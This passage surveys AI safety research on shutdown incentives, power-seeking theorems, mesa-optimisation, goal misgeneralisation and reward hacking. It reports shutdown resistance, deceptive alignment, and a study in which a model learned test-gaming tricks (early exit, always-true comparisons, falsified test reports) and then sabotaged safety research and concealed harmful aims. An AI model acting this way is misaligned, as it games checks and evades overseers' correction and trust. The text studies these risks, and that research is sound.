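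The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 90% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and waiting is worth 9, so it gains only 1 by waiting. If it is completely sure, it gains nothing. The advantage also shrinks if the person makes mistakes. When the person chooses wrongly 20% of the time and the robot is undecided, waiting is worth ½ × 0.8 × 10 − ½ × 0.2 × 10 = 3. The table shows how much better waiting is than acting at once:

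| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Person never errs | Person errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | −1 |
| 100% | 0 | −2 |

In this example the robot should wait only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but it involves the same trade-off. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the child switch it off.

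An ordinary reinforcement learning agent takes its reward as given, which puts it in the bottom row of the table. It never gains by waiting, and it loses whenever the person might wrongly stop it. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't tell which actions were worth proposing. The robot's uncertainty has to match how much it knows.

Another assumption of the game is that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, study the person until it was sure and then decide for itself. The robot must also have the right idea of whose wishes count and how those wishes show in behaviour. Otherwise, it can become confident of the wrong answer and stop deferring. The game therefore shows that an agent can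 have a good reason to accept an off switch, but designers still have the hard task of giving it the right kind of uncertainty.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Another approach is to remove the agent's preference for running longer. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on small grids where they could press a button to delay shutdown. The training rewarded the agents for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for not favouring longer or shorter games. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

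Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and two in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects two. An agent that is neutral about the game's length extends it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still extend it only half the time and average 50.5. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices a lot for safety, because there are often good reasons to keep a useful machine running. He is right about the loss, although a company might accept it for an agent whose failure could do great harm.

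### One shutdown state and three alternatives

These models all start with a particular goal or kind of agent, but the argument about instrumental goals concerns most goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) were the first to prove a general result of this sort for reinforcement learning. They revised the paper until its publication in 2021.

An agent might have to choose between shutdown, which is permanent, and a hall with three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. Shutdown and each of the rooms has its own reward per step, and the agent cares about its average reward in the long run. If the four rewards are 7, 4, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 7 in six of these, so it is the best choice in a quarter of cases, and going to the hall is best in the rest. The same is true of any four different numbers, so if all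 four rewards are drawn at random in the same way, shutdown is best with a probability of one quarter. With 99 rooms, the probability falls to 1%.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they take the best return available from a situation, average it over many possible reward functions and scale it to a single step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that is shut down can expect a reward of 0.5, since it has no choice. An agent in the hall can pick the best of three rooms and expect 0.75. Going to the hall gives the agent more power, and it is also the better choice for most reward functions.

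The full theorem covers much larger environments. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. Among all the versions of a reward function made by exchanging rewards between states, the larger set contains the best outcome in at least as many versions as the smaller set does. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player about to be caught has one "game over" screen ahead in one direction and thousands of possible futures in the others. Staying alive is best under most reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated to Pac-Man's usual score.

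The tendency depends on a long horizon. An agent at the fork that cared only about its next reward would be as likely to prefer shutdown as the hall. The better choice also does not always bring more power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn rewards.

### Optimal policies and trained agents

The theorem is based on counting reward functions, but developers don't choose theirs at random. If a designer gives shutdown a high enough reward, an optimal agent will choose it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The counts also depend on how the world is described. If the rewards distinguished between three ways the world might look after a shutdown, and the agent could bring about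 any of them, shutdown would be best in half the cases at the fork instead of a quarter.

A larger gap separates optimal policies from trained ones. The theorem covers agents that act optimally for their reward in a finite, fully observable world. Trained agents are seldom optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues wrote that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power, though they expected the main conclusions to generalise. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, has a chapter extending the theory to learned policies.

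In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár asked what an agent would do in a situation it had never met, assuming it had learned some reward function consistent with its training. If the agent would choose shutdown under one such function, they could make a second function by swapping the rewards for shutdown and for another state the agent could keep returning to. Under the second function, an agent with a long enough horizon would avoid shutdown. Both functions fit the training equally well, because training never covered those states. If all such functions are equally likely, and there are many states to swap with, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

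Thorstad rejects the assumption that all reward functions are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal a garden snake won't wonder whether to steal an unattended albino snake, and modern AI systems also apply what they have learned to similar cases. This is a strong objection to the assumption, but we still don't know which lessons an agent will apply to new cases, or whether it will obey a request to shut down or treat it as an obstacle to its task. The next section discusses whether training produces agents that maximise a reward at all.

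### "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"

Some prominent researchers think the worry comes from imagining machines as people. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the urge to survive and dominate is a product of evolution, so machines, which haven't evolved, won't have it unless someone builds it in. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argued similarly in a 2020 debate with Stuart Russell that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't determine what those goals are.

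Omohundro and Bostrom agree with much of this. Bostrom warns against expecting human passions in machines, and his argument requires that intelligence and final goals can vary separately. But the chess robot has no survival instinct and stays on only because it can't play chess otherwise. Russell, one of the four researchers behind the off-switch game, makes the same point about a robot sent on an errand: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The remark about evolution therefore doesn't answer the argument. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), Omohundro recalls that people in his audiences stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him over the argument.

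LeCun made a better objection, arguing that designers would include safeguards in a robot's objective, and that only incompetent ones would leave themselves no way to add more if it misbehaved. Engineers do correct faulty rewards in this way, as OpenAI could have done with its racing boat. But an agent pursuing a goal has the same reason to prevent changes to that goal as it has to avoid being switched off. Adding safeguards later works if the agent is too weak to interfere, or if its designers have already given it a reason to accept correction. The sceptics are confident that engineers will manage this in time, while Russell thinks it requires a different way of building agents.

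The argument also doesn't apply to every system with a goal. AlphaZero plays superhuman chess, but it has no representation of its computer or of anyone who might unplug it. For the argument to apply, an agent must know that people can switch it off and have some way to stop them, as an assistant with access to a company's computers might.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes between what would help an agent and what it will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one must show that an agent would want power enough to accept terrible consequences for people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a related objection by another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, who argues that random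 desires make certain choices more likely but don't guarantee them. The paper replies that it can derive the direction of the incentive without assuming anything about how goals are distributed, but it concedes that one can't predict what an agent will do from an incentive of unknown strength.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He doubts that this claim predicts much in general, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, it predicts least about the weak agents that researchers can safely study.

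Thorstad's reluctance to rob banks depends on his other values, so the dispute is about what an agent values besides its task, and how strongly. The theorems can't settle that question, and experiments have only begun to. In current tests, some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, though clearer instructions often reduce or eliminate the behaviour.

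## When a trained agent pursues something other than its reward

The theorems about power describe agents that act optimally for their reward, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about tampering assumes an agent that tries to maximise it. Training does not guarantee either property. It strengthens behaviour that earned reward in the past, and a network can produce that behaviour for reasons unrelated to reward. This observation changed the debate from about 2019, because it meant that training with even a perfect reward could produce an agent with the wrong goal.

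### Intention, reward and learned goal

The designers' intention, the reward they specify and the goal the trained network pursues can all differ. The designers of the CoastRunners boat wanted it to race but rewarded it for hitting targets, so the reward did not match their intention. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) focuses on the gap between the reward and the network's own goal.

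In one example, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward in these mazes, so the reward does not favour either behaviour. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may navigate expertly to a red object, even though the designers made no mistake in the reward.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, the problem of matching the reward to the designers' intention, from inner alignment, the problem of matching the network's goal to the reward. Reward modelling addresses only outer alignment. Once training ends, the reward no longer affects the agent's actions, which depend on the weights that training produced.

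### A network that searches for itself

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that earn more reward. If it finds a network that also plans by searching, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

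Their argument has four premises:

- Training can produce a network that searches, because planning helps with many tasks.
- Nobody writes that network's objective, so it has whichever one training happened to find.
- Several different objectives can lead to equally good results in training.
- The network can still plan well in new situations, so a wrong objective leads to effective action of the wrong kind.

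The maze makes the premise about several objectives plausible. The premise that training would produce networks that search was much more speculative. Researchers had built networks with planning procedures designed in, and had shown that some networks could learn optimisation algorithms, but Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which mesa-optimisers arise were "very poorly understood". They also assumed that a network that searches would have a coherent objective, though they said they didn't know whether search was necessary or sufficient for one.

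Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the argument with an analogy to evolution, although they didn't expect it to "live up to intense scrutiny". Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes. Plants do this by following rules that evolution has already selected. People also make plans, and some plan not to have children. A selection process can therefore produce planners whose aims differ from what it selects for.

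They worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a network understands what training rewards and earns the reward only as a means to another objective, perhaps to keep training from changing that objective. Such a network would behave well as long as it expected good behaviour to help, so a good record in training would be weak evidence about what it would do later.

### Running past the coin

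*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental examples of a trained agent competently pursuing the wrong goal. Laurent Orseau, who had helped devise the delusion box and safe interruptibility, joined the project later. The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are generated by software. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10.

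The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents generally ignored it and went skilfully to the end of the level. When the researchers trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels, this failure became roughly two thirds less common. Placing it randomly in more levels reduced the failure further.

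The share of coins collected can be misleading, because a randomly placed coin often lies on the route to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment on 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, but a policy that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but it may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it. The paper promotes a company's own remedy, but these figures are for the standard agent.

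Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just to the right. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates value gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a coin made no clear difference to them. The part that chooses actions had therefore learned to go right, while the part that estimates value had learned to favour the wall. An agent like this doesn't have a single goal that one could identify just by inspecting its network.

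Another of their experiments is closer to the argument about instrumental goals, because the agent learned to pursue a means to its reward and kept doing so when this no longer helped. The agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the main difficulty. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

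### Competent failure

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent's abilities still work in unfamiliar conditions but serve a goal that matched the intended one only in training. When learned systems fail in such conditions, it is usually because their abilities stop working, as when a CoinRun agent gets stuck or runs into an enemy. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from specification gaming, because a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, whereas the robot that flipped a Lego block earned a high reward.

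Langosco and colleagues proposed a precise way to distinguish an agent that is pursuing some reward from one that is following fixed reactions to what is in front of it. The method compares these two explanations of the agent's movements. They tried it on simulated paths across a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of about 7%. The method clarifies the idea, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so it doesn't give developers a usable test.

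*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed why an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that loses its competence. The agent, trained at DeepMind, had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that visited them in that order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a guide that used a wrong order. The agent followed the guide and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe its own reward. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 in this task, whereas skilfully following a bad guide earns a large negative total.

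More varied training works well when designers know what to vary. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples for reward and shields to protect itself from monsters. After training on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, it kept collecting shields in longer games after all the monsters were gone. Training on games of 100 steps fixed this, because the agent also practised without monsters. Designers can easily prescribe longer games or randomly placed coins once someone has noticed the problem, but in a complicated task, many features may occur together throughout training without anyone realising it.

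Neither set of experiments confirms the whole 2019 argument. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and an agent can keep moving right without any internal search. Their results support the premise that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal, but not the more speculative premise that training produces networks that search.

### Reward as a training signal

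Alex Turner, who had led the work on power-seeking theorems, argued that safety researchers were often wrong about what reward does. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward and leave its task unfinished rather than finish the task and get no reward. He thought deep reinforcement learning would probably not produce agents whose main aim was reward.

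His argument applies most directly to policy-gradient methods. In simplified form, these methods change the network after each action as follows:

change in weights = α × advantage × direction that makes the action more likely

Here α is the learning rate, and the advantage measures how much better the result was than expected. Reward affects the size of the change and whether it makes the action more or less likely. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input. Turner grants that AIXI, which does receive it, "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", but he doesn't think AIXI resembles agents produced by real training.

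Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns about the button and is able to press it. Turner questions whether it would, since training has never strengthened a decision made for the sake of the button. The robot may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press it again, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. In this case, the instrumental goal of keeping its aims unchanged would discourage the robot from tampering with its reward.

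Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the bin. Proofs that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward don't show that a trained agent will pursue reward, because they require the agent to try everything. A real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself, and if a robot never presses its own reward button, training can't reinforce pressing it.

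Other safety researchers replied that rewards are rarely accurate enough for this argument to hold. Suppose a grader makes mistakes on 2% of training tasks. A model that always does the task properly earns full reward on 98% of them, while one that predicts the grader's verdict can earn it on all. If the model finds those mistakes during training, reinforcement will favour predicting the grader. Hubinger also objected that the 2019 paper had already made the main point, since it says that nobody knows how to get an agent that optimises a specified reward.

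Turner's argument removes one motive for tampering with the button, the desire for reward, but an agent that doesn't care about reward may still have another. His essay, which grew out of conversations with Quintin Pope, includes Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent changes to its values that it didn't endorse.

Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he hadn't analysed agents that start out as language models. These models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already produce thoughts about it that this later training can strengthen. He later said this made reward optimisation seem more likely to him, but he still predicted that standard training wouldn't produce it spontaneously.

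### Promises and graders

A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what its developers want behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

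The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The differences are more informative than the individual rates, because the documents may have made both copies more honest by drawing attention to promises. Across 14 programming tests, o3 also followed the grader's supposed taste in coding style more as training went on, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others.

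These results weaken the case that reward plays little part in what trained models aim at. But the researchers define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does. Their definition covers any model that acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The experiment also didn't test whether o3 would give up its task altogether in exchange for a higher number. The released o3 had further training, so the rates don't describe the product people used.

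### From cheating to sabotage

Training can also spread bad behaviour to situations where it earns no reward. In the November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic model tried to sabotage safety research after learning to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers had told the model about three tricks, either in training documents or in its instructions. It could exit before any test could fail, make every comparison come out as true, or alter the test report to turn failures into passes.

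Anthropic tested the model's behaviour in other settings before and after it learned to cheat. Reading the documents didn't make it misbehave more widely, but learning to cheat did, even though nobody had rewarded the wider misbehaviour. Besides the sabotage, it cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers simply asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning in which it planned to hide harmful aims behind a reassuring answer.

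Standard safety training with chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three remedies were more effective: preventing the cheating, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and telling the model that cheating was acceptable (inoculation prompting). Inoculation prompting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. It probably works because a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to act like a system that defies its developers.

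In a separate study of inoculation, Anthropic found that it could be hard to predict which wording would work, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Outsiders couldn't repeat the study exactly, because Anthropic's model and training tasks are private. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK government's AI Security Institute rebuilt it with four openly available models and the same three tricks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they report that the models readily learned to cheat when their instructions described the tricks but told them not to cheat. When only the training documents described the tricks, two of the four models learned to cheat.

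The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One of the worst models framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but misbehaved in 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on three others. A comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat also began to misbehave slightly more, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from cheating. Two of the models misbehaved more after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic hadn't found. The results for inoculation were unclear, and on two tests the highest rates of misbehaviour came from models that had received inoculation prompts.

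Golechha and colleagues also noticed that a model penalised for moving too far from its original behaviour still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This is a problem for anyone who monitors a model's reasoning, though the researchers saw it in only a few runs.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), departed further from Anthropic's design by leaving out the documents and letting two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, discover ways to cheat in a more varied set of programming tasks. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, and it often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. Both models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores stayed near zero on Anthropic's six tests of wider misbehaviour,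 apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling a model during training that cheating was terrible and that it must never do it. The model cheated less for a while, then resumed, and its behaviour elsewhere hardly changed. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation for inoculation, that cheating against instructions is enough to make a model misbehave more widely.

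The models are probably not immune to broad misalignment, since both developed it when the researchers trained them directly on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model trained on documents about reward hacking may learn to treat cheating as part of a bad character, while a model that discovers many separate tricks may learn only a set of techniques. They also admit that their training may have been too weak or too narrow. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same tasks with and without the documents, which neither replication did in full.
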